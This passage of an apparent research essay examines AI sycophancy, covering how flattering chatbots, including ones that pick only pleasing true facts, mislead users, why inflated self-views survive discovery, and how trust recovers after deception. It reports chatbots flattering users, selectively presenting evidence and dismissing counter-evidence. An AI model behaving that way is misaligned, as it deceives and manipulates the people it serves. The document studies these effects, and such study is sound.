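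An informed user knows that replies may be sycophantic and how a sycophantic reply works, but not how common such replies are. They start by treating every rate of sycophancy as equally likely, then revise their estimate of it along with their belief about the claim. False certainty was far rarer among informed users. PPC Land, an advertising trade publication, notes that the researchers' chart for informed users runs only to 1.5%, while the one for naive users runs to 60%. But informed users' rate of false certainty was still significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, and it declined from about 60%.

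Flattery is easier to detect when nearly every reply supports whatever the user has just said. An informed user soon notices, stops giving the replies any weight and keeps their belief close to 50:50. They learn nothing, but they avoid a false belief, much like the writer who returns to 0.30. A chatbot that is sycophantic a third of the time gives enough honest replies to remain worth listening to, but the user can't always tell which ones are honest.

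A user who has discovered flattery can make the correct revision and still occasionally be misled. Even a perfect reasoner who acts on 99% confidence should expect to be wrong about once in a hundred times. Chandra and colleagues compare the result to one from economics, in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even when the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor's strategy is.

### Why selected truths are harder to detect

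Chandra and colleagues also tested a sycophantic chatbot that could report only true facts but could choose which ones. It has a real choice only when the two facts available in a round point in opposite directions, which happens in 48% of rounds. If the user voices a false opinion, an impartial chatbot will support it 40% of the time, a chatbot that picks a pleasing truth whenever it can will support it 64% of the time, and one that invents facts will support it 100% of the time. A user will quickly notice constant agreement, but needs a long conversation to distinguish 64% from 40%. Yet that difference is enough to make most of the facts the user hears favour the error, even though most facts in the world favour the truth.

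Restricting the chatbot to true facts helped naive users, though it did not remove the risk. Informed users did worse with the truthful sycophant than with the one that made things up. Their false certainty was significantly above the impartial baseline from 20% sycophantic replies upwards, and it kept rising at levels where the inventing chatbot's effect had declined. The researchers suspect that selecting facts leaves fainter statistical traces than inventing them, which fits the percentages above. Similarly, an AI giving feedback on a draft can list the draft's real strengths and leave out its flaws. The writer can check every compliment, find each one accurate, and still be badly misinformed.

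Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, studied this kind of selection with real people. They first considered a reasoner who tells an AI their current guess and receives examples that the AI has generated to fit it. If the reasoner mistakes these for independent evidence, then on average across many such reasoners:

average belief after the example = belief before the example

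People who keep seeing examples that fit their own guess become more and more confident in it, but as a group they get no closer to the truth. This can happen even if they don't want the guess to be true.

The researchers then gave 557 people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated how likely their guess was to be right, and received another sequence from a version of GPT-5.1. One version chose sequences that fitted the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 for someone who thought the numbers went up by two. Another chose sequences that broke it, such as 2-8-14. A third gave random even numbers, a fourth had no instructions about which sequences to show, and a fifth was told to make people feel intelligent and correct.

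Among participants who saw random sequences, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who used the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. Confidence fell by 56.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first group and rose by 5.4 in the second. Results for the version designed to confirm people's guesses were similar to those for the ordinary one, with 8.4% finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points. Of those who used the version instructed to flatter, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary version, which suggests that the choice of examples, rather than the compliments, hindered people here. Participants who saw random sequences were more likely to drop out before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the confirming group), but too few left to explain so large a gap. The puzzle took about five minutes and participants had nothing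 at stake, so the effect may differ in size for beliefs that people care about.

Someone who learns afterwards that the AI picked its examples to suit their guess has no reason to think the guess is wrong. They should go back to roughly the confidence they had after seeing 2-4-6, the last evidence the AI did not choose.

### How real users differ from the model

Simulated users in Chandra and colleagues' model hear only from the chatbot, but a real writer can show the draft to someone else. In the worked example, an honest reviewer's verdict would raise the writer's belief from 0.32 to 0.79 or lower it to 0.09, so one outside opinion would change that belief far more than any further thought about how often the AI flatters.

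Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, extended this work with a mathematical model in which a chatbot's agreement and the user's liking for flattery reinforce each other. In the model, strong and genuine outside evidence can reverse even an entrenched false belief, though this is harder when the chatbot selects facts to please the user. They also suggest testing a chatbot by starting several separate conversations, each leaning slightly towards a different answer, and seeing whether it supports all of them. They did not try either idea on real users.

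Outside evidence helps less if the user asks the same chatbot for its opinion of it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined real conversations and found that chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. The chatbots also attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages.

Real people also reason less well than the simulated users. Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well humans could resist, so if it can go wrong, people can too. This is plausible, but some departures from ideal reasoning offer protection. A stubborn person who barely reacts to anything a chatbot tells them will never become 99% sure of a falsehood on its word, though they won't learn much from it either. Simulated users who leaned towards the truth from the start also went wrong less often. Only experiments with people can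 show how they weigh advice and whether warnings help them.

Real users don't know the figures given in the worked example, but they can ask themselves what they thought of the work before the AI commented on it, and return to that opinion or one slightly higher. This is hard after months of praise, because they may no longer remember what they first thought. If an AI had already praised the outline, their opinion of the first draft was inflated too.

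## Why an inflated view of oneself can survive the discovery

Discovering the flattery directly corrects a user's belief about the AI, but the user must still revise their belief about their own work or talent, which the praise had inflated. In the worked example, the writer should lower that second belief from 0.77 to 0.32. To do this, they have to work out how much of it came from the praise and subtract that amount.

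People often keep a belief even after the evidence that produced it has been discredited, which psychologists call belief perseverance. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly by giving people false feedback and then admitting that it was false, a step called debriefing.

### The suicide-note experiments

The classic demonstration is *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, 1975). Across two experiments, 60 female high school students and 144 female undergraduates tried to tell genuine suicide notes from invented ones, supposedly as a measure of social sensitivity. The experimenters told some that they had succeeded and others that they had failed, whatever their answers, and later explained that they had assigned these results at random.

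*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) reports that the participants understood and accepted the debriefing. Yet those who had been told they did well still rated their ability more highly, and expected to do better on future notes, than those who had been told they did badly. In the second experiment, observers who watched the feedback and overheard the debriefing also kept their impressions of the participant's ability.

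Ross and colleagues compared two kinds of debriefing. In an outcome debriefing, people learned that the feedback they had received was false and random, but much of the false impression remained. In a process debriefing, they also learned how such impressions can outlast the evidence for them, and this was generally enough to remove their false views of themselves. Most users who discover AI flattery get something closer to an outcome debriefing, because they learn that the praise was unearned but not why they might go on believing it.

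### Three explanations

One explanation is that people think of reasons for a result and still believe those reasons after the result is discredited. Someone who hears that they are good at spotting fake suicide notes may remember how well they read their friends' moods, and that memory is just as vivid after they learn the result was false.

Anderson and colleagues tested this idea with 70 Stanford undergraduates. Most of them read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, whose cases suggested either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that cautious people do. They wrote a page explaining the pattern. Two-thirds of these students then learned that the researchers had made up the evidence and did not know the true relationship themselves. Finally, everyone estimated how much more often good firefighters would choose the risky option than bad ones, in percentage points:

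| Cases suggested that | Not debriefed | Debriefed |
|---|---|---|
| risk-takers do better | 41.8 | 31.7 |
| cautious people do better | −10.9 | −5.5 |

Students who had seen no evidence about which firefighter succeeded put the difference at 19.4 points, so a full correction should have brought both debriefed groups to about that figure, but neither got even halfway there. The groups had only 10 or 20 students each, but the other two measures of belief gave similar results. In a second experiment, the researchers varied whether people wrote an explanation, and concluded that explaining was part of the reason the beliefs persisted.

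*The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions* (Miketta, 2018) reviews evidence for and against the idea that the effects of false feedback persist because people think of reasons to believe it. Fleming and Arrowood (1979) found that the effects persisted less if people had to count backwards from 200 in threes before the debriefing, which presumably kept them from thinking of reasons. But in a study by Johnson and Seifert (1994), an immediate correction and one that came five minutes later worked equally well. If people needed time to think of reasons, the immediate correction should have worked better.

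A second explanation is that people store a denial alongside the original claim instead of erasing the claim. To understand that a high score was false, a person has to think of a high score, and that thought can still influence their next guess. In a 1978 study by Carroll, which Miketta also reviews, people who only imagined an outcome showed as much perseverance as people who had to explain it, which fits this explanation better than the first.

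Research on false memories offers a parallel. *What happens after debriefing?* (Greenspan and Loftus, 2021) describes an earlier study in which interviewers led people to believe they had ridden in a hot-air balloon as children. Of those who developed a false memory, 38% stopped believing in the ride after the debriefing but still had some memory of it. One participant accepted that the ride had never happened but added, "I really still have images of the balloon."

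The third explanation is that people favour conclusions that flatter them. Guenther and Alicke tested it in 2008 by giving people false feedback on a word-identification task while others watched. After the researchers retracted positive feedback, the recipients and the observers held on equally to their beliefs about the recipients' ability. After they retracted negative feedback, the recipients held on to those beliefs less than the observers did.

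Observers had nothing to gain from believing in someone else's success, so a wish to feel talented can't be the main reason that discredited praise survives. That wish seems mostly to help people dismiss criticism they learn was baseless, since it gives them no motive to stop believing a discredited compliment. That leaves the first two explanations, which probably both contribute, to account for most of the survival of praise.

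### Attempts at a better debriefing

McFarland, Cheam and Buehler repeated the suicide-note experiment in 2007. As Miketta recounts, the outcome debriefing failed again and the process debriefing did better. A third version, which the researchers called a revised outcome debriefing, worked best. It told people that their score was false and that the test did not measure any ability. The researchers suspected that people who hear only that their score was false start wondering about their real score, and use the false one as a starting point. If the test measured nothing, there is no real score to wonder about. This was also the only version that stopped people from dwelling on the result.

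Miketta then tried the revised version on feedback that people were likely to care about more, in work published as an article with Malte Friese in 2019. In the first of five experiments, some students spent four minutes on very hard word puzzles that they believed were an intelligence test. They solved an average of 1.25 out of 12. The experimenter marked their answers in red pen, and a fake journal article gave the usual score as 7.2. Other students tried easier puzzles and got no feedback. Half of each group read a debriefing before rating themselves against the average student on a seven-point scale, and the other half rated themselves first.

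Among students who were not debriefed, those who had failed the supposed test rated themselves 4.16, compared with 4.72 for the others. Among debriefed students, the ratings were 4.17 and 4.78. All the debriefed students had ticked a box confirming that they understood what they had read.

Across the four experiments that measured well-being, negative feedback lowered a combined measure of mood, self-esteem and self-perception by 0.65 standard deviations. People who had read a debriefing were still 0.55 below the comparison group. The written debriefing therefore helped little, and a spoken one did not reliably help more, although Greenspan and Loftus cite this research as an example of an improved debriefing that tends to work better.

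These results are better evidence about criticism than about praise. Students in the first experiment had also actually struggled with the puzzles, and a debriefing could not undo that experience. The effect on self-perception was not entirely consistent either. When Miketta reused the puzzles in the fifth experiment, failure did not significantly change how students rated themselves, even before the debriefing.

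The second experiment came closer to flattery. Eighty-one students recorded short videos introducing themselves for what they believed was a study of online dating. They then received ratings from two strangers, who were actors working for the experimenter and had never seen the videos. Half of the students received glowing ratings, averaging 6.3 out of 7, and half received poor ones, averaging 1.9.

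| Feedback | Self-perception, not debriefed | Self-perception, debriefed | Mood, not debriefed | Mood, debriefed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glowing | 4.89 | 4.78 | 4.03 | 3.70 |
| Poor | 4.41 | 4.46 | 3.00 | 3.33 |

Students who learned that their glowing ratings were fake were in a somewhat worse mood than those who hadn't yet learned it, but they thought almost as well of themselves. With about 20 people in each group, the difference in mood fell just short of statistical significance. The study also had no group without feedback, so the remaining gap in self-perception between praised and criticized students could come from lasting effects of the praise, the criticism or both.

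Debriefing has worked better on false beliefs about facts. Greenspan and Loftus showed people a video of a theft, then asked them questions containing false details, such as a woman's red jacket when the jacket was grey. In the first study, with 373 participants, some still endorsed the false details about a week after an ordinary debriefing. In the second, with 439, an enhanced debriefing that named and described the false information eliminated its effect. It is much harder to name everything that months of compliments have added to someone's opinion of their novel.

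Debriefing may also protect people from later falsehoods. *Fool me twice* followed up 630 people six months after a study in which they had read invented political news. Greenspan and Loftus report that people who had taken part in that study and been debriefed were less likely to fall for other fake stories. A user who discovers flattery could likewise become better at resisting new flattery while still believing some of the earlier compliments.

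### Liking the flatterer anyway

A pleasant feeling can also outlast the information that caused it. In a 2002 study by Sherman and Kim, which Miketta describes, people were taught pleasant or unpleasant meanings for Chinese characters, then told that the true meanings were neutral. They remembered the true meanings but still preferred the characters that had first been given pleasant ones.

Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta found something similar with flattery in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). Participants read a leaflet in which a department store praised their taste in clothes. According to Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far*, they overwhelmingly recognised the praise as flattery with an ulterior motive. The researchers distinguished people's explicit, considered attitude to the store from their implicit, automatic one.

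HKUST, the Hong Kong university where Chan and Sengupta did the research, summarises three experiments:

- In one, some participants had five seconds to answer each question about the store, so they had little time to correct their first reaction. They rated the leaflet and the store's sincerity far more favourably than people who could take as long as they liked.
- In another, participants chose between a coupon from the flattering store and one from a store that had not flattered them. Of those who chose immediately, 54% took the flattering store's coupon. Of those who chose three days later, 80% did.
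- In a third, participants read about drawbacks of the store, such as high prices. Their explicit attitude worsened but their implicit attitude did not.

Because 54% is close to an even split, people who had just seen through the flattery may have discounted it almost completely. Three days later they had apparently stopped discounting it, but the good feeling remained. Scientific American also reports that implicit attitudes were a better predictor than explicit ones of how likely people said they were to buy from the store. A user may therefore be most sceptical of an AI just after catching it flattering them, and may warm to it again within days without changing their mind about what it did.

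However, these experiments measured people's opinions of the store, not of their own taste. The only evidence that self-image was involved is indirect. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who had first written about something they wanted to change in themselves than on people who had first written about a trait they valued.

Miketta looked for an implicit effect on self-image by testing how quickly people pair words about themselves with words such as "intelligent" or "stupid". In the two experiments that included this test, feedback made no significant difference to the results, even before the debriefing. The evidence that people stay fond of the flatterer is therefore stronger than the evidence that they keep a hidden belief in their own talent.

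### How AI praise differs

In laboratory studies, participants usually get a single result on an unfamiliar task, and the correction follows within minutes. Praise from an AI can build up over months, is about work that matters to the user, and usually comes with reasons.

An inflated view of oneself is probably harder to give up when the AI gave reasons for its praise. In Johnson and Seifert's study, false information continued to influence people after it was retracted if it came with a causal explanation, but not if the researchers had simply stated it. An AI might tell a novelist that the opening chapter is gripping because it withholds the narrator's name. After discovering the flattery, the novelist can dismiss the word "gripping" and still find the explanation persuasive.

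Davies found in 1997 that people who wrote their own explanations for an outcome held on to their beliefs more firmly than people who read explanations written for them, even very convincing ones. The novelist is therefore likely to be most at risk if they have built on what the AI told them, perhaps by defending the opening to a friend or writing three more chapters in the same style. Allan Brooks had done a lot of this by the time he turned to Gemini.

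Repetition should strengthen perseverance too, because later opinions build on earlier ones. Someone who has received one false score knows what to disregard, but a user who has received hundreds of compliments would have to reconsider each decision that followed from them, including decisions they no longer connect with the AI. None of the experiments described here lasted long enough to test this.

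An inflated view that comes from AI praise could be easier to correct when people have other evidence of their ability. An experienced novelist can look to reviews, sales and rejections, whereas few people know how good they are at judging suicide notes and so have little to check false feedback against. This advantage may be smaller than it seems, since Ecker and colleagues found in two studies of corrected news reports that people's earlier beliefs did not affect how well a correction worked.

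Users may also have better grounds for trusting the correction. In the laboratory, it comes from the same person who has just admitted to lying, and participants may suspect another trick. A user who submits a deliberately weak idea and sees the AI praise it has found the flattery for themselves. (A user who relies on the AI's own confession is in much the same position as the laboratory participant.)

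McFarland and colleagues' most successful debriefing doesn't carry over completely to AI flattery. A user can learn that the AI's praise didn't measure how good their novel is, but the novel is still good or bad to some degree, and they will naturally keep wondering how good it is. If they can't get an outside opinion, they may start from the AI's verdict and adjust it too little.

Looking for faults in one's own work may help, but looking for too many can backfire. Nestler found in 2010 that people who thought of a few reasons for the opposite outcome held on less to a discredited belief, while people who had to think of many did not benefit. This is probably because reasons are hard to find after the first few, and the difficulty makes the opposite outcome seem less plausible. A user who tries to list twenty weaknesses in a business plan and gets stuck after four may end up reassured.

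Some beliefs that survive the discovery are justified. The laboratory feedback was random, so participants had no reason to keep the beliefs it gave them. But an AI's praise may point to real strengths, and a user who has checked one of them against the text can reasonably keep believing in it. Researchers would need a comparison group that never received the praise, like the one Anderson and colleagues used, to measure how much of a user's remaining confidence is mistaken.

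### When confidence collapses instead

The Reddit user who abandoned a project after learning about ChatGPT's flattery had the opposite reaction. The experiments on perseverance don't rule this out, because their results are averages, and a group can remain too confident overall even if a few members have lost all confidence in themselves.

Laboratory studies also leave out much of what might cause a collapse. Their participants had not chosen to rely on the source of the feedback, spent weeks acting on it or told their friends about it. Kruglanski and Freund suggested in 1983 that people may cling to discredited feedback because giving it up means admitting that someone fooled them. A user who does admit it may decide that they are a poor judge of their own work. This new belief comes from the discovery, not the praise, and could lower their opinion of a project to well below where it started.

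Discouragement can look much like lost confidence. In Miketta's dating experiment, learning that praise was fake seemed to lower people's mood more than their self-regard. Discouraged users might likewise give up on a project without thinking any less of it. The Reddit user described losing both confidence and motivation, and the post doesn't show which led to quitting. To learn whether discovery causes overcorrection, researchers would have to ask people how good they think their work is, separately from whether they still want to do it.

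## Whether users see a lie or a malfunction

The Reddit user who abandoned a project lost confidence in it when people began to describe ChatGPT's flattery as intentional. The praise would have been worth just as little if those people had blamed a software fault. In the worked example, a writer whose AI praises automatically 90% of the time should end up at 0.32 whatever the reason for that praise. The reason matters more for how much the user should trust the AI and the company that made it afterward.

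Withdrawing a faulty update should stop a chatbot's flattery if the update caused it. But if the company wanted the chatbot to flatter customers because flattered customers keep paying, its next model may flatter them too, perhaps less obviously.

### Three kinds of trust

Drawing on earlier research, Levine and Schweitzer (2015), in *Prosocial lies*, distinguish three qualities that lead people to trust someone: ability, integrity and benevolence. Applied to an adviser, they give three kinds of trust:

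- Trust in competence is the expectation that the adviser has the knowledge and skill to judge the matter.
- Trust in honesty is the expectation that the adviser's statements match its actual assessment.
- Trust in goodwill is the expectation that the adviser is trying to help.

Suppose an AI calls a user's weak business plan excellent. If it would also have praised the plan as a stranger's work, it probably can't recognise a weak plan, and the user should doubt its competence. If it finds the flaws when the user presents the plan as a stranger's, it is competent but its praise was not honest. If it praises plans because happy customers renew their subscriptions, the user has reason to doubt the AI's goodwill, or at least the company's.

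AI models seem to fail both by giving in to users and by judging poorly. Naveed and Fain's most agreeable model did as well as the others on neutral questions but went wrong when a user pressed for a particular answer, so it did not lack ability. Poor judgment looks more likely in GPT-4o's reviews of conference papers, because it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7 even though there was no author in the conversation to please.

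A single discovery can also damage all three kinds of trust. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, people who saw labels exposing the chatbot's tactics and hidden aims rated it as less reliable, less ethical and less well-intentioned than people who saw no labels. The chatbot did have a harmful aim, so the lower ratings of its intentions were accurate.

### Broken trust with and without deception

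Lying can do lasting damage beyond the damage done by the bad behaviour it accompanies. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow separated the two effects with a money game in *Promises and lies* (2006). In each round, a participant had $6 to keep or pass to a partner. Passed money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to give back. The 262 participants thought they were playing with another person, but the researchers had fixed the partner's choices in advance. The partner returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. Participants learned what the partner had chosen even if they had kept their money.

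Before each of the first two rounds, half of the participants received messages in which the partner falsely offered to return $12. The other half received no such messages. Before the third round, some people in each half got a promise that the partner would return $9 every time from then on, some got an apology for taking so much, some got both and some got neither.

Among people who received neither a promise nor an apology, the lies slowed the recovery of trust but did not deepen the initial loss. In the third round, after both groups had lost out twice, the lies made no difference to whether participants passed their money. By the sixth round, after the partner had returned $9 three times in a row, deceived participants were 36 percentage points less likely to pass it than the others.

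The researchers also estimated where passing would eventually level off. The shares below follow from their estimates of long-run earnings. The ratings come from a survey after the last round, and 7 is the most trusting.

| Message before round 3 | Long-run passing, no lies | Long-run passing, after lies | Final trust, no lies | Final trust, after lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 52% | 3.48 | 2.21 |
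| Promise | 90% | 60% | 4.77 | 2.65 |
| Apology | 92% | 58% | 3.99 | 2.31 |
| Both | 86% | 73% | 4.85 | 2.64 |

When the partner had not lied, good conduct alone brought the passing rate back to about nine in ten. A promise sped up this recovery, raising the rate in the third round by 58 percentage points, but made no difference in the long run. After lies, the same promise raised the third-round rate by only about 7 points. The apology had no significant effect in either case.

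Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that trust damaged by deception never fully recovers. That is a strong claim to base on five rounds of good conduct and projected long-run figures. The partner also apologized for being greedy but not for sending false messages, and the researchers acknowledge that a more specific apology might have worked. Still, the design favored the partner in one respect, because participants who stopped passing still saw the partner behave well, whereas a user who gives up on a chatbot doesn't see how it behaves afterwards.

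### When the lie is kind

The partner in that game lied to take people's money. Users often enjoy AI flattery, and people judge a lie differently if they think it was meant kindly.

Levine and Schweitzer studied this with a coin-flip game. A sender knew that the coin had landed on heads and told a receiver which side to bet on. If the receiver bet correctly, the sender got $2 and the receiver nothing. If the receiver bet wrongly, the sender got $1.75 and the receiver $1. Lying therefore cost the sender $0.25 to get the receiver $1. Receivers then learned the coin's result and the payoffs, and played a money game like the one above with the same sender. When the sender had lied, 56% of receivers passed their money, compared with 32% when the sender had told the truth.

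The liar did not have to make a sacrifice to be trusted. In another experiment, participants read about a sender who could benefit both players by lying. They passed money to 59% of the senders who had lied and 36% of those who had been honest. This situation is closer to AI flattery, which can please the user and also keep them as a customer.

Passing money mostly requires trust in the other person's goodwill. To measure trust in honesty, the researchers devised a second game, in which a partner reports whether a jar contains an odd or even amount of money. The participant can rely on the report and receive $1.50 if it is true and nothing if it is false, or verify it and receive $1 either way. In the final experiment, 457 people first learned that their partner in the coin-flip game had either lied four times to help the receiver or told the truth all four times at the receiver's expense.

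| Partner's record | Passed money (goodwill) | Relied on the report (honesty) |
|---|---|---|
| Four kind lies | 57% | 37% |
| Four costly truths | 40% | 57% |

Kind liars gained trust in their goodwill and lost trust in their honesty, at least compared with people who had a record of telling the truth. Compared with strangers, they may have lost nothing. When Levine and Schweitzer tried the jar game on 198 people who knew nothing about their partner, only 31% relied on the report, which is not significantly different from 37%. A long record of honesty earned extra trust, and the kind liars did without it. (The two groups came from different populations, so the comparison is rough.)

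In these three experiments, the honest partners were also unhelpful, because the truth cost the receiver money. In another experiment, some partners told a truth that helped the receiver, and people trusted them about as much as they trusted kind liars. Honest criticism of a draft usually helps the writer too. Levine says in a piece for Chicago Booth that most people would see false praise of a presentation as a benefit if the person hearing it could do nothing with the truth. Someone who asks an AI about an unfinished novel can use the truth to improve it. Once they realise they missed that chance, they may doubt the AI's goodwill as well as its honesty. A user who only wanted comfort might still think the flattery was kind.

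### Why dishonesty is harder to live down

People tend to treat one dishonest act as more revealing than one poor performance. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, trace this to people's assumption that an honest person never cheats. One fraud by an accountant therefore seems to prove dishonesty, whereas one mistake doesn't prove a lack of skill, because even a skilled accountant can have a bad day. Good conduct afterwards doesn't help much, since a dishonest person can also behave well when it suits them.

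The researchers showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant whose former colleagues had accused her of understating a client's income on a tax return. In some versions they said she hadn't known the tax rules, and in others that she had done it on purpose. She either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. An apology generally worked better when the accusation concerned her knowledge, but when it concerned her honesty, students who saw her deny it rated her integrity higher, were more willing to hire her and would give her more responsibility. Ratings of her competence, and a general measure of willingness to take a risk on her, did not show this pattern.

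In the first experiment, the students did not know whether she was guilty. In a second experiment they found out, and if she was guilty, they trusted her more when she had apologized than when she had denied it. Users can easily show that an AI flatters, so a company that denied it would probably be found out and lose more trust than if it had apologized. But the first experiment suggests that admitting to a technical fault loses less trust than admitting to dishonesty. Companies therefore have a reason to describe flattery as a malfunction even when it isn't one.

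A more capable model may not regain the trust of users who think it lied to them. *When does competence matter* (Zheng, 2023) found that competence increased trust only when the trusted person also had good character.

Recovery also depends on whether people believe that character can change. In *How Implicit Beliefs Influence Trust Recovery*, Michael Haselhuhn, Maurice Schweitzer and Alison Wood used another version of the $6 game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *I'm sorry, I've changed, I promise*, participants read an essay arguing either that people can become more ethical or that they can't. Their partner, actually a computer, then kept their money in the early rounds, apologised and promised to do better. Trust recovered mainly among people who had read that character can change.

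People may find it easier to believe that a chatbot has changed than that a person has, since they know that companies replace their models. But users who blame the company have to decide whether the company has changed.

### What users think caused the flattery

Noshin and colleagues found that Reddit users explained ChatGPT's flattery in three main ways. Some blamed its training. One of these users traced the flattery to human raters' preference for agreement, and another thought ChatGPT had picked up people-pleasing from human writing and would probably never lose it. In both accounts, nobody set out to deceive anyone. A user who accepts either account should trust the model less when they have revealed the answer they want, and may think the company careless. Their trust should return if the company retrains the model and the flattery stops.

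Others saw a business decision. One compared ChatGPT to social networks that companies design to hold people's attention. Another pointed to a published copy of GPT-4o's standing instructions to match the user's tone and "vibe". This is weak evidence of a plan to flatter, because a model can match someone's tone without praising their work. If the company did choose flattery to keep its customers, users should doubt its honesty and goodwill, and a corrected model should reassure them less, because the company still profits from pleasing them. Moving to a rival helps only if the rival behaves differently, and it may have the same incentives.

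A third group held users responsible. One said that the chatbot reflects back whatever people put into it, and another said that everyone's taste for affirmation shapes its behaviour. People who blame their own prompts may go on trusting both the model and its maker, and try to ask better questions. This can be too forgiving of the model and its maker. Naveed and Fain's model gave warmer feedback when users merely said they had written the work, which is not a request for flattery.

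The three explanations are compatible, and the GPT-4o episode fits all of them, since users' ratings shaped the training and OpenAI chose to launch the resulting model. A user who accepts only one explanation may therefore trust the company too much or too little.

The Reddit posts don't show that how a user explains the flattery changes their trust. Someone who is already angry with OpenAI may find the business explanation more convincing, in which case the distrust came first. To test whether the explanation affects trust, researchers would have to give people different explanations for the same flattery and measure each kind of trust.

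### Whether a model can lie

Levine and Schweitzer define deception as passing on information that intentionally misleads someone. One can argue that by this definition AI flattery is never a lie, because a language model has no intentions. Training has only made it more likely to generate some answers than others. On this view, its false praise is like a high reading from a faulty thermometer, and a user who feels betrayed has misunderstood what they were dealing with.

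Whether models have anything like intentions is disputed. Even if they have none, a company can deceive people with a model if it knows that the model's praise is inflated and lets users take it as a real assessment. Similarly, a shopkeeper who knows that the shop's scales read too heavy and keeps using them is cheating the customers, even though the scales themselves can't lie.

It therefore matters a great deal what the company knew and when. OpenAI didn't test the GPT-4o update for sycophancy, which looks more like carelessness than deceit, although some expert testers had doubts that gave the company a reason to look further. A company would be in the shopkeeper's position if it measured the flattery, found that it kept people subscribed and said nothing, but not if it published its measurements and was working to reduce the flattery, even if some remained.

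Users can rarely tell whether they are seeing a lie or a malfunction. Smith and colleagues point out that manipulation can emerge from training without anyone giving a malicious instruction, which makes its source especially hard to recognise.

When users decide how much to rely on a model, its intent may matter less than whether the cause of the flattery is still there. Schweitzer and colleagues expected lies to do lasting damage because they show that the harmful act was deliberate, and so likely to happen again. A tendency that comes from training is also likely to recur, whether or not there was intent. A user who dismisses flattery as a malfunction could therefore be too quick to assume it has stopped. However, a company can retrain a model in a way that nobody can retrain a dishonest person.

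### Whether apologies, explanations or a new version restore trust

Recent experiments on chatbots mostly concern factual errors. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people make small talk with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which told them something false, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, Drew, a web page or an "expert" chatbot corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.76 after the web page and 4.79 after the expert. Ratings of its expertise followed the same pattern.

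Some participants took Drew's self-correction as a sign of honesty and its error as a good-faith mistake. One person who heard about the error from the expert decided that Drew had been friendly "to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie to me". Drew had made the same error in both cases, and nobody had told this person it was deliberate. Friendliness that people enjoyed at the time can later look like a tactic, and a user who discovers actual flattery has more reason to see it that way.

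Sen and Lee found that trust was higher after self-correction than after correction by someone else. They measured trust only at the end, so they could not tell whether self-correction restored the trust Drew had before the error. Self-correction may also work less well for flattery, since a model that agrees with everything will readily agree that it was wrong.

Ashktorab (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 people three kinds of chatbot apology for factual errors, fabrications and biased answers. People generally preferred apologies that explained what had gone wrong to routine or empathetic ones, but their preferences varied with the person and the kind of error. A preference for explanations doesn't mean that they repair trust.

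Research on robots has tested trust more directly. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a study by Bai and Chen in which trust recovered most when the failure was blamed on outside causes and least when it was attributed to a lack of integrity, much as Kim and colleagues' results suggest. In a study by Esterwood and Robert, apologies, denials, promises and explanations all failed to fully restore trust, though the robot kept making mistakes and left little time for recovery. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that apologies, explanations and promises lose their effect as violations accumulate, and that a robot that breaks a promise loses more trust than one that used a simpler repair. This is discouraging for repairing trust after AI flattery, because a user who discovers the flattery may learn of hundreds of violations at once. A model that promises to be honest and then flatters again could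 leave the user more distrustful than if it had promised nothing.

Improving the model might rebuild more trust than an apology. Sen and Lee cite robot research in which demonstrated improvements, or "model updates", raised trust above its starting level. But people have to be able to see the improvement. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed five reasoning questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate AI 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. When they did not learn the answers, they could not tell the two apart, and the inaccurate AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%.

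A user who asks a new model about their novel is in much the same position, because nobody tells them the correct answer. Submitting a chapter with deliberate flaws would give them a known answer to check against. None of these experiments replaced a flattering assistant with a corrected version and tracked users' trust through the change, so it is still unknown whether a new version restores trust.

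Trust could also return even if the AI has not improved. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. A new model that flatters more subtly than the old one might therefore regain users' trust sooner than one that has learned to criticise them.

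## When distrust spreads beyond the praise

Users who discover flattery can also end up trusting an AI less than it deserves. The Reddit user who stopped trusting ChatGPT altogether had at least caught it contradicting itself on several subjects. Someone who knows only that it overpraised an essay has much less reason to doubt everything else it says.

### Where distrust can spread, and when it should

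Distrust can spread in three directions:

- from an AI's praise to its other answers, as when a novelist stops believing its account of copyright law
- from one AI to others, as when a ChatGPT user assumes that Gemini flatters too
- from one company to the industry, as when a user decides that no AI company is honest with its customers

Flattery is a good reason to suspect an assistant of another fault only if whatever caused the flattery would also cause that fault. A tendency to please can distort a factual answer once the user has revealed the answer they want, but it should have little effect on arithmetic. Suppose a user thinks that one assistant in five is unreliable on facts. If 90% of the unreliable assistants flatter and 60% of the reliable ones do, catching an assistant flattering should raise the user's estimate that it is unreliable from 20% to 27%. If both kinds flatter equally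 often, the estimate should not change.

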